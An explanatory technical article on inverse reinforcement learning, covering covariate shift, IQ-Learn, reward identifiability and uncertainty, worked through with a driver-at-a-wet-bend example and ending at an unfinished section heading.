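# Covariate shift and reward uncertainty in inverse reinforcement learning, and what a learned dynamics model can do about them

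## Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal, expressed as a reward, from a record of its behaviour. A reward assigns a number to each thing the agent might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The agent in the record is called the expert, regardless of its skill, and the agent trained from the record is called the learner.

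The problem arises when people have records of decisions but not of the reasons for them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of an economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots.

AI safety researchers took up IRL for a related reason. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, and a capable system that optimises a badly written reward will optimise its mistakes too. People's behaviour is evidence of values they never spelled out, so a machine might infer those values by observing it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to formulate IRL, is the best-known advocate of this idea. It depends on the inferred reward being accurate in situations where nobody has observed a person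 acting, which is where the inference is weakest.

### A driver at a yellow light

Suppose a driver commutes along the same road every morning and is approaching a traffic light. A state s is everything relevant about the moment, here the car's speed, its distance from the junction and the colour of the light. An action a is what the driver does next, such as braking or accelerating. The transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) give the chance of each next state s′. If the driver brakes while the light is yellow, the car will probably be slower a second later, and the light will be either still yellow or red. The driver's policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

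The reward r(s,a) is the score for taking action a in state s. For example, it might subtract a little for every second of delay and a lot for running a red light. Later rewards count less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

One more quantity matters throughout. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

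ρ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s | π)

The factor 1−γ makes the occupancy sum to one. For the commuter, nearly all of the occupancy lies on moderate speeds in the correct lane, and almost none on sliding sideways through the junction. Apart from a constant factor, a policy's total expected reward is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a) over all pairs, so changing the reward for sliding sideways barely changes the expert's total. The record rules out a reward so high that the driver would have skidded on purpose, but it is consistent with a wide range of lower values.

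### An expert who usually picks the better action

In the maximum-entropy model, the expert maximises expected discounted reward plus the entropy of the policy, which grows as the policy spreads its probability more evenly over the actions. This allows for occasional odd choices. If we instead assumed that the expert always takes the single best action, one odd choice would contradict every sensible reward. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total of reward and entropy after the expert takes action a in state s. The soft value V(s) is the same total counted from state s, before the expert chooses an action.

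In any one state the expert then has a small problem to solve: choose probabilities q_a that maximise Σ q_a Q(s,a) − Σ q_a log q_a. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier η to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives Q(s,a) − log q_a − 1 − η = 0. So q_a is proportional to exp Q(s,a), and substituting it back gives the value:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

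Suppose braking has a Q-value of 2 and throttling has a Q-value of 1. The model then predicts braking 73% of the time. The state has a value of 2.31, slightly higher than the Q-value of braking because it also includes entropy. Adding ten to both Q-values doesn't change the predicted probabilities. This is a first sign of reward ambiguity, which means that many rewards explain the same behaviour.

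Econometricians reached the same formula from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best option, but the value of each option includes a random bonus that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that, with the right distribution and scale for the bonus, the two models imply the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so an observer cannot distinguish them from a log of states, actions and next states.

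What ties Q to the reward is the soft Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], with s′ drawn from P(·|s,a)

For a given reward and given transition probabilities, exactly one bounded Q satisfies it. Moving one term across gives the inverse Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

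Given a Q-function and the transition probabilities, an analyst can compute the reward for an action by subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from the action's Q-value. Suppose γ is 0.9 and braking, with a Q-value of 2, leads to a red light (value 1) with probability 0.8 and a still-yellow light (value 3) with probability 0.2. The expected next value is 1.4, so the reward for braking is 2 − 0.9 × 1.4 = 0.74. A second analyst with the same Q-function who thought the two outcomes equally likely would get 0.2. Both analysts predict the same behaviour from the driver at this light, and they disagree about the reward only because they disagree about the dynamics.

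### IQ-Learn: fit Q first, read off the reward afterwards

The standard form of maximum-entropy IRL is a contest between a reward and a policy:

max over r, min over π: E_ρE[r] − E_ρπ[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, H is the policy's discounted entropy, and ψ is a penalty that keeps the reward from growing without limit. The goal is to find a reward under which the expert outscores every other policy. The naive method runs reinforcement learning in full for each candidate reward.

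Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the inner run by changing what the algorithm searches over. For a fixed policy, the inverse Bellman equation pairs each Q with exactly one reward, so a search over Q-functions can replace the search over rewards. For a fixed Q, the best opposing policy is already known, since it is the exponential formula above. What remains is a single function to maximise:

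J(Q) = E_ρE[ φ( Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)] ) ] − (1−γ) E[V(s_0)]

The expression inside φ is the reward that Q implies, so maximising the first term raises the implied reward of what the expert did. The second term subtracts the value of the starting states s_0, which is the most that any policy could collect under the implied reward, entropy included. This stops the algorithm from giving everything a high reward. The function φ also penalises the reward. A common choice is φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), which penalises rewards more the further they are from zero, with α setting the strength of the penalty. J is concave in Q, so any local maximum is also a global one, but this guarantee does not extend to the weights of a neural network that represents Q.

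Kang's analysis of this objective is revealing. Along the expert's trajectories, the discounted differences V(s) − γV(s′) cancel in sequence until only the starting value is left. If one ignores the squared penalty for a moment, J therefore collapses to the expert's average of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the average log-probability that the learned policy gives to the expert's actions. Maximising that is plain imitation. The transitions enter only through the penalty, and so does any preference among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. The offline version, for use with a fixed dataset and no further interaction, shows this openly:

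minimise over Q: −E_ρE[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) E_ρE[(Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)])²]

After training, Garg and colleagues compute a reward for each transition as Q(s,a) − γV(s′), and averaging this over next states gives r(s,a). For a state-action pair in the record, the next state is also recorded. For any other pair, the next state has to come from the real environment or from a dynamics model, P-hat, which is a learned estimate of P.

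### Why copied actions drift

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from an expert. It uses supervised learning on the expert's recorded behaviour to predict the action from the state, without inferring a reward. Its weakness is covariate shift, which *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) defines as a difference between the training distribution, which is the expert's distribution over states, and the test distribution, which is the learner's own.

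*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates covariate shift with a driver approaching a yellow light. A human driver brakes because of the light or a pedestrian, but in the recorded data the best single predictor of braking now is having braked a moment ago. A cloned policy learns to rely on this. If it brakes once by mistake, that braking becomes part of its next input, so it keeps braking. Tests on held-out data don't reveal this problem, because the expert produced that data too.

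Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let ε be the learner's error rate on states the expert visits, T the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake the learner is still on the expert's path, so the chance of making a first mistake somewhere in the episode is at most Tε. After it, the learner may be in territory the data never covered and may pay the full cost on each remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the two gives

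J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is total cost. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds the obvious cap, that the extra cost cannot exceed the length of the episode.

The bound is tight. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems in which the extra cost grows with the square of T. It also describes DAgger, an algorithm that can avoid this growth. DAgger runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. If the error rate on the learner's own states is ε, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately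 afterwards. On a road where the expert can easily correct a mistake, u is small, but at a cliff edge it can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case even a learner that can query the expert does no better than cloning.

How much a task suffers from this depends on coverage, which Spencer and colleagues measure by dividing how often the learner visits a state by how often the expert does. If this ratio never exceeds C, cloning's extra cost is at most TCuε, which is linear in T. If the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, the ratio is infinite. The quadratic bound then still applies to a learner that cannot represent the expert's policy exactly, unless it can ask for more demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues also found that the benchmarks then in common use were easy by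 this standard and that plain cloning solved them well, so a good score on them was weak evidence about how cloning would do on harder tasks.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (December 2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues found the drift in language-model agents that fix software bugs over dozens of turns. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and the students were two smaller models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to imitate it. The team picked 10 bug-fixing problems at random and generated 50 runs per model. At each turn, they used an embedding model to convert the whole history of the run, which the agent conditions on, into a vector of 4,096 numbers. They then fitted Gaussian distributions to groups of ten vectors and compared student with expert using the Fréchet distance, which measures how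 far apart two Gaussians are in mean and spread.

The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept climbing after that. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close to one another, so small samples probably do not explain the gap. Some of the growth may still come from the measure, since each history contains all the earlier turns and so an early difference remains in every later history.

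The training results are better evidence that the drift does harm. Lauffer and colleagues let the student start each run, handed it to the expert at a random turn, and trained only on the expert's part. The larger student initially solved 31.2% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 expert-only runs raised this to 36.0%, while training on a mix of 961 handed-over runs and 961 expert-only runs raised it to 39.0%.

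### What a learned reward was supposed to fix

Researchers expected IRL to avoid compounding errors. The usual reason, given in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), is that a learned reward ranks whole trajectories, whereas cloning fits one decision at a time. A learner that has drifted towards the kerb can learn that staying there scores badly and steering back scores well, even if the expert never demonstrated that manoeuvre.

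They also made the claim precise by showing that IRL and matching the expert's occupancy measure are dual forms of the same optimisation problem. With no penalty on the cost function, the resulting policy matches the expert's occupancy exactly. Their own method, GAIL, trains a classifier to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's and rewards the learner when the classifier mistakes its pairs for the expert's. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that with this approach error grows linearly with episode length instead of quadratically, but the learner must practise in a simulator.

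In the offline setting, the learner has no simulator to practise in, and every expectation in the offline form of IQ-Learn is taken over the expert's data. Nothing in the objective therefore directly fixes Q at states the expert never reached. The neural network extrapolates Q at those states, and the inverse Bellman equation carries the extrapolated values into the reward. *CLARE* (2023), which proposes an offline IRL algorithm, calls this reward extrapolation error and attributes it to covariate shift. Matching the expert's occupancy exactly would not solve this. Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment, a finite sample gives most state-action pairs an estimated occupancy of zero, so a learner that matched it exactly would have to avoid all of those pairs, including safe ones, just because they are missing from the data.

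A learned dynamics model is the natural substitute for the missing simulator. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) fits one to recorded transitions from other, often worse, policies, then trains the learner inside it with a penalty where the model's predictions are uncertain. The model also adds a new source of error. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) warns that a fixed dataset covers only part of the real dynamics, and that the resulting inaccuracies compound during training and degrade both the reward and the policy.

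### Three shifts under one name

The literature uses "covariate shift" for at least three mismatches, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

The quadratic bound arises because the learner visits different states from the expert. The car ends up near the kerb, for example, and the log has no examples of driving there. Expert corrections help, and so does practice in a simulator when both the simulator and the reward are reliable.

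A dynamics model also has a mismatch between the state-action pairs it was trained on and those at which the algorithm queries it. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two-stage fitting, in which the model is trained first and then held fixed while the reward is learned, so nothing corrects it when the learner's policy leads to queries about unfamiliar pairs. Even if the learner visits only states the expert visited, the algorithm will query the model about actions the expert did not take in those states.

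Long predictions make the problem worse. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) treats the environment as a second agent to imitate. A model trained to predict one step at a time is then a clone of the environment, and it drifts over many steps much as a driving policy trained by behavioural cloning does. Policy optimisation then tends to favour actions whose predicted outcomes are better than their real ones.

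The last mismatch is between the environment that produced the data and the one where the learner is deployed. The commuter's tyres may wear down, or the commuter may move to a city with shorter yellow lights. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards IQ-Learn recovers depend on the environment's dynamics, so a learner cannot simply reuse them in a new environment.

The problem is harder when the expert acted on information missing from the log, such as traffic bulletins the driver heard. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that when such unrecorded factors are distributed differently in the expert's data and in deployment, imitation can produce catastrophic policies and may be impossible. The expert's data remain usable under any such hidden shift if the true reward is available, but in IRL the reward is unknown. Even an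 accurate dynamics model fitted to the old environment does not help until someone collects transitions from the new one.

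## What demonstrations can determine about the reward

Demonstrations leave the reward uncertain even if the learner never leaves the states the expert visited and the environment never changes. This uncertainty has three parts, which a single decision is enough to show. Some of it shrinks with more demonstrations, some comes from gaps in them, and some would remain even with infinitely many.

### A wet bend

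On wet mornings the commuter reaches a sharp bend and can either slow down, the safe action, or hold speed, the risky action. A car that holds speed slips with probability p = 0.1 into a skid, a state with value −10. Otherwise both actions lead to the open road beyond the bend, a state with value 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The chance of a skid lowers the Q-value of the risky action by 0.9 × 10 × p, so the soft Bellman equation gives

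Q(safe) − Q(risky) = r(safe) − r(risky) + 9p

Suppose the commuter slows down 90% of the time. In the maximum-entropy model, the Q gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two choice probabilities, log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. Subtracting 9p = 0.9 leaves a reward gap of 1.297, which is how much more the commuter values slowing down than holding speed, before counting any risk of a skid.

To get this number, the analyst had to know how bad a skid is. An analyst who gave the skid a value of 0 would find a reward gap of 2.197, and one who gave it −60 would find −3.203, meaning that the commuter enjoys speed and slows down only for fear of skidding. All three analysts predict the same 90/10 split, so observing more wet mornings cannot show which of them is right, a problem called reward ambiguity.

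The analyst also had to know the choice split and the slip probability. In practice, both are estimated from counts, with a sampling error that shrinks as the counts grow. If the commuter never held speed in the wet, there is nothing to count, so any figure for the risky action comes from the form of the analyst's model rather than from evidence about the bend. The error in that figure is reward extrapolation error.

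### What survives unlimited data

Economists had the central result first. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much behaviour leaves open in dynamic discrete choice models. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the corresponding theorem for the maximum-entropy model. Suppose the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Then two bounded rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy if and only if there is a bounded function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, such that

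r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

for every state and action, with s′ drawn from P(·|s,a).

To prove the "if" part, let Q₁ be the soft Q-function for r₁, and consider Q₁(s,a) + Φ(s) as a candidate for r₂. Adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in a state raises that state's soft value by Φ(s). The discounted expected value of the next state therefore rises by γE[Φ(s′)], which cancels the term subtracted in r₂, so the candidate satisfies the soft Bellman equation for r₂. That equation has only one bounded solution, so the candidate is the soft Q-function for r₂. The policy stays the same because Φ(s) is added equally to the Q-values of all actions in a state.

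For the "only if" part, take the logarithm of the formula for the policy, which gives Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), and substitute it into the inverse Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

If two rewards produce the same policy, subtracting one of these equations from the other cancels log π(a|s). The remainder has the required form, where Φ is the difference between the two value functions.

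The same equation implies that, for any value function, exactly one reward has that value function and explains the behaviour perfectly, as Cao and colleagues prove. A problem with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards, but the policy has only n(k−1) independent probabilities because those in each state sum to one. This leaves n free numbers, one for each state. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the simplest compatible reward, log π(a|s), which is higher for actions the expert takes more often. At the bend, changing the value of a skid from −10 to −60 means choosing Φ = −50 for the skid and zero elsewhere. This raises the reward of holding speed by 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.5 and moves the reward gap from 1.297 to −3.203.

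The theorem also assumes some things that choices do not reveal. Magnac and Thesmar show that exactly one set of utilities fits the data once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random bonuses, and the agent's present and future preferences for one reference option. Changing any of these gives another set that fits equally well. In particular, a model of an agent who plans ahead always has an equivalent in which the agent cares only about the present. The commuter might have γ = 0, give skids no thought, and dislike speed by 2.197. Their proof covers two periods, and they say it extends easily to any finite number.

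*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) points out that demonstrations cannot separate the size of the reward from the weight on entropy, because doubling both leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. The paper sets the entropy weight to one, which fixes the unit of reward by convention.

A good fit also cannot confirm that the model of the expert is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward in the maximum-entropy model. If the expert does not choose actions as the model assumes, the analyst still recovers a well-defined reward, but it may not be the one that motivated the expert. The recovered reward may also differ from the expert's if the expert has mistaken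 beliefs. For example, a commuter who thought that the car could not slip would have a reward gap of 2.197.

### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity does not affect comparisons between policies as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Along any policy's trajectory, the discounted extra terms cancel in sequence, as the value differences do in IQ-Learn's objective, and leave only Φ(s₀). This term does not depend on the policy, so every compatible reward gives the same difference in value between two policies. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare policies with log π(a|s) in place of the reward, without choosing among the compatible rewards. Ranking policies on the commuter's own road therefore requires good estimates of the commuter's policy and of the dynamics, but not the true reward.

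The cancellation fails when the dynamics change, because the γE[Φ(s′)] term in the learned reward is still an average over the old next states. Suppose the city resurfaces the bend and cars no longer slip. If a skid is really worth −10, the commuter's Q gap falls to 1.297 and the commuter slows down 79% of the time. The analyst who assumed −60 has a reward gap of −3.203 and wrongly predicts that the commuter will hold speed 96% of the time, even though both rewards fitted the old data perfectly.

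*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities cannot be guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under another. The same holds if the discount factor changes, even slightly. Transfer to new conditions is one of the main reasons to learn a reward instead of copying actions, so this ambiguity is a problem in the setting where people most want to use IRL.

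### Knowing the reward of one action

The standard remedy in economics is to supply the missing number for each state from outside the data. Suppose the analyst knows the reward of one action a_s in every state s. Two compatible rewards must then agree on that action, so the theorem requires

Φ(s) = γ E[Φ(s′)], with s′ drawn from P(·|s,a_s)

in every state. Let M be the largest absolute value that Φ takes. The right-hand side can never exceed γM in size, so M ≤ γM, and since γ is below 1, M must be zero. Only one reward is left.

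The analyst can compute it in three steps, which Kang sets out for the case in which the known reward is zero. With a known reward of g(s) they go as follows. Differences between log-probabilities give the differences between Q-values within each state. The value function then comes from an equation that involves only the known action:

V(s) = g(s) − log π(a_s|s) + γ E[V(s′)], with s′ drawn from P(·|s,a_s)

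Repeatedly substituting an estimate of V into the right-hand side converges to the only bounded solution. Once V is known, the log-probabilities give every Q-value and the inverse Bellman equation gives every reward.

In John Rust's study of bus-engine replacement, the action with a known reward is replacing the engine, because an engine has a price. Calling a tow truck could play the same role in the commuter example. If a driver who skids almost always calls one and then carries on as before, the price of the truck, in the same units as the reward, determines the value of a skid.

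Kang describes the known-action rule as a normalisation that fixes the level of the reward without limiting which preferences the model can represent. This is true, but the choice of level can affect predictions. Analysts often set the known reward to zero in every state. The equation for V then contains no negative term, so every state, including the skid, has a value of at least zero. Predictions for the old road are unaffected, but a prediction for the resurfaced bend could be badly wrong. If the known action has the same reward in every state, the convention only adds a harmless constant to the reward. Otherwise, the error adds a term of the Φ form to the recovered reward.

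Magnac and Thesmar examined two assumptions that economists often make, that the process has a final date and that some choice ends it for good, and found that neither is enough to determine the utilities. The analyst still needs to know the utility of the reference option in every period. To estimate the discount factor as well, the analyst can add an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that some observed variable changes the agent's prospects but not the current value of one option.

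In many problems, no action has an obvious reward, or the expert seldom takes the one that does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* relaxes the rule by requiring only the average reward in each state under some reference policy. In medicine, for example, past outcomes under standard care could supply that average. The method first estimates the expert's policy by classification, then fits a Q-function by regression and computes the reward from it. In the paper's experiments, it was more stable than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that relies on one action with a known reward, when that action was rare or there were many actions.

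### Other ways to narrow the set

Demonstrations in a second environment can help determine the reward without a known price. Cao and colleagues prove that if two experts have the same reward and act under sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Suppose the analyst also observes the commuter on a second bend, where a car at speed slips with probability 0.3 but the rewards are the same, as are the values of a skid and of the open road afterward. If the commuter slows down 98.2% of the time there, the Q gap is about 4.0, which is 1.8 more than at the first bend. This increase must come from the extra 0.2 of slip probability. If D is how much less a skid is worth than the open road, then 0.9 × 0.2 × D = 1.8, so D = 10. The analyst can then calculate the rewards at the bend.

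Cao and colleagues warn that how well this works depends on how much the environments differ. If the second bend had a slip probability of 0.11, the Q gap would rise by only 0.09. An analyst could easily miss a change that small, because a thousand observations of the first bend alone leave a standard error of about 0.105 in the Q gap.

Another option is to restrict the form of the reward, usually by assuming that it depends on the state and not on the action. At the bend, this forces r(safe) to equal r(risky). The whole Q gap must then come from the risk of skidding, which requires a skid to be worth 24.4 less than the open road. This answer is unique, but it is wrong if the commuter also dislikes speed itself.

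Adversarial IRL (2017) relies on this kind of restriction. It trains a classifier as GAIL does, but builds the classifier's score from a reward part and a Φ part in the hope that training will separate them. Kang finds that under deterministic dynamics, a fully successful run recovers only log π(a|s), which is the same information that the choice frequencies contain. This leaves the reward ambiguous unless it depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are connected and covered well enough, and training reaches its exact optimum.

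An analyst can also use a mathematical criterion to choose among the compatible rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) selects one by least squares, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it. This gives a definite target, for which the paper proves error bounds. The paper calls the selected reward a canonical representative of the compatible rewards, but it may not be the reward the expert actually had. The squared penalty in IQ-Learn has a similar role, and the reward it selects may not be the expert's either.

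### States and actions missing from the record

The identification theorem takes as given the expert's policy and the transition probabilities in every state. Cao and colleagues estimate both by counting. They estimate the policy as the share of visits to a state on which the expert took each action, and the transition probabilities as the share of those attempts that led to each next state. These estimates converge to the true values if every state-action pair occurs infinitely often. A state the expert cannot reach has no counts, so the formula for the reward there lacks both log π(a|s) and the averages over next states. The theorem does not narrow the reward in such states even to a family with one free number per state. Belomestny and colleagues accordingly define compatible rewards only on states that the expert visits.

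Missing data remain a problem even with a known action, because the equation for V links each state to the states that follow that action. An analyst who lacks data on one of those later states cannot finish the calculation for the earlier state either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* avoids this problem by assuming that every recorded transition ends in a region of states that the data cover.

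In the maximum-entropy model, the expert eventually tries every action in every state it keeps visiting, so an action is missing from the demonstrations only because the sample is too small. But a commuter who holds speed on 10% of wet mornings has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never doing so in ten of them. For practical purposes, an action missing from the demonstrations is as unobserved as an unreachable state.

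Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, ask what a fixed dataset can establish when it omits parts of the dynamics. They drop the entropy term and assume the expert always takes one best action in each state, so its choices give inequalities between Q-values instead of exact gaps. They look for the feasible reward set, which is every reward that makes the expert optimal, instead of selecting one reward. Earlier work required the expert to be optimal in every state, including states it never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues require only that no policy earn more than the expert from the starting distribution, and prove that what the expert would do in unreached states is then irrelevant.

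Where the other actions lead still matters. To decide whether slowing down was optimal, the analyst must know what would have happened without slowing down. A dataset reveals the transition probabilities only for the state-action pairs it contains, so even an infinite dataset can leave many candidate dynamics that fit it equally well. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set is not learnable in this case, but that it lies between two learnable sets. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under all of the candidate dynamics, and the super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one. These are the tightest learnable bounds on the feasible set, and all three sets coincide if the data cover every state-action pair.

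Suppose a more cautious commuter always slows down for the bend in the wet, and the values of a skid and of the open road are still −10 and 0. Slowing down is optimal if r(safe) − r(risky) + 9p is at least zero. An analyst who knows that p is 0.1 can conclude that the reward gap, r(safe) − r(risky), is at least −0.9. Without any record of a car holding speed, p could be anything from 0 to 1, so only gaps of at least 0 are certain to be feasible, but gaps as low as −9 remain possible.

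Lazzati and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the only data come from a deterministic expert, every reward in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. This is because there are always candidate dynamics under which the alternative leads to the same next states as the expert's action, so the expert's choice can be optimal only if its immediate reward is at least as high. An analyst restricted to rewards that are certainly feasible could therefore never conclude that a driver dislikes braking but brakes to avoid something worse. Lazzati and colleagues observe that this brings IRL close to behavioural cloning, with the same limitations. The restriction disappears if the analyst knows where the alternative leads and it leads somewhere different. This is a strong argument for fitting a dynamics model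 to diverse data, meaning transitions recorded from agents other than the expert, because such data can change which explanations of the expert's behaviour the analyst may consider.

Real datasets are finite, so Lazzati and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, PIRLO, that allows for error in the estimated transition probabilities. It sorts candidate rewards into those that are feasible with high probability, those that are infeasible with high probability, and those that cannot be classified from the data. They ran it on highway driving data with rewards simple enough for a person to read. An analyst can use it to check a reward produced by another IRL method. The algorithm works with finite sets of states and actions, and extending it to larger problems is future work.

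### How much error comes from the choices and how much from the dynamics

Return to the original commuter, who slows down 90% of the time, and suppose that the analyst has 1,000 visits to the wet bend, with 900 safe choices and 100 risky ones. The usual approximation for the standard error of a log ratio of counts gives

√(1/900 + 1/100) ≈ 0.105

for the Q gap. The 100 risky tries also provide the estimate of p, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03. The reward gap contains p multiplied by 9, so this contributes 9 × 0.03 = 0.27. Once the number of risky tries is given, whether the car slips is independent of what the commuter chose, so the errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares, which is 0.29. The analyst would report a reward gap of 1.297 with a standard error of 0.29, most of it from the dynamics.

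With only 10 visits, nine safe and one risky, the error from the choices grows to √(1/9 + 1) = 1.05. The estimate of p now comes from a single try, so it is 0 if the car did not slip and 1 if it did. The reward gap is then 2.197 or −6.803, respectively, and neither is near 1.297.

The analyst might see another 100 risky tries, made by other drivers whose cars slip as often as the commuter's. These drivers may have quite different preferences, so their choices are not evidence about the commuter's reward, but how often their cars slip is good evidence about the road.

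| Data | Error from choices | Error from dynamics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expert visits | 0.105 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 10 expert visits | 1.05 | estimated gap is 2.197 or −6.803 | – |
| 10 expert visits and 100 other risky tries | 1.05 | 0.27 | 1.09 |

These figures are optimistic because they take the values of a skid and of the open road as known. In a full problem, the analyst must estimate those too, and errors in one state spread to the states that lead to it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds this effect for a method that recovers a Q-function from an estimated signal, such as the log-probabilities of the expert's actions. On average over the data, the error in the Q-function is at most √κ/(1−γ) times the error in the signal, where κ is the largest ratio between how often a reference policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain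 it. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 4, the error can grow twentyfold. If the reference policy reaches a pair that the data lack, κ is infinite and the bound does not limit the error.

Even an analyst who can sample any state-action pair at will faces a heavy cost. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that estimating the feasible reward set to within ε takes a number of samples of order at least

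(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the episode takes eight times as many.

The normal approximation behind the standard errors is also crude at 10 visits. Two risky choices instead of one would have lowered the estimated Q gap from 2.197 to 1.386, and with no risky choices the estimate would have been infinite. A Bayesian or interval estimate describes this asymmetry better than a single standard error.

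With 10 visits from the expert, the extra tries keep the estimate from depending on one slip, but the total error stays near 1.09, and even a perfect simulator of the road would lower it only to 1.05. With 1,000 visits, perfect knowledge of the dynamics would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.105. Better knowledge of the dynamics removes error in p but not in the choice frequencies, which only more observations of the expert at the bend can reduce.

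## Measuring how uncertain the learned reward is

The standard error of 0.29 at the wet bend came from a hand calculation for one decision, with the value of a skid already known. A real problem has thousands or millions of state-action pairs. To rely on the reward, an analyst needs an error bar for each pair, including those the commuter never tried.

### A probability distribution over rewards

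Bayesian IRL begins with a prior p(r), a probability distribution over reward functions that the analyst chooses before seeing any demonstrations. Bayes' theorem then reweights each reward by how well it predicts the expert's choices:

p(r | data) ∝ p(r) × Π exp(βQ*_r(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*_r(s,b))

The product runs over the recorded state-action pairs, and the result is called the posterior. Q*_r is the expected discounted reward when the agent takes action a and acts optimally afterwards, with no entropy bonus. The rationality coefficient β is zero for an expert who chooses at random and large for one who almost always picks the best action. The uncertainty about the reward of a state-action pair is the spread of the posterior at that pair.

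At the bend, let g be the reward gap between slowing down and holding speed, and let D be how much less a skid is worth than the open road. With a known slip probability of 0.1, the Q gap is g + 0.09D. Suppose an analyst's prior for g has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the prior for D has mean 10 and standard deviation 10. After 1,000 visits with 900 safe choices, and with β = 1, the posterior for g has a mean of about 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Infinitely many visits would lower the standard deviation only to 0.82, because demonstrations determine only the sum g + 0.09D, not g and D separately. The posterior includes this reward ambiguity, but the amount depends on the prior. If the prior for D had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the same 1,000 visits would give g a standard deviation of 0.14.

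The prior has even more influence where the data have gaps. If the demonstrations provide no information about a state-action pair, the posterior there equals the prior, so a narrow prior produces a narrow error bar without any evidence. A prior that links the rewards of similar states lets evidence from visited states inform estimates for unvisited ones. This helps if the true reward changes smoothly, but is misleading if the reward drops suddenly, as at a cliff edge. No prior is obviously neutral. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that the most popular prior in the literature induces a biased distribution over the expert's policies.

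### Why sampling is slow

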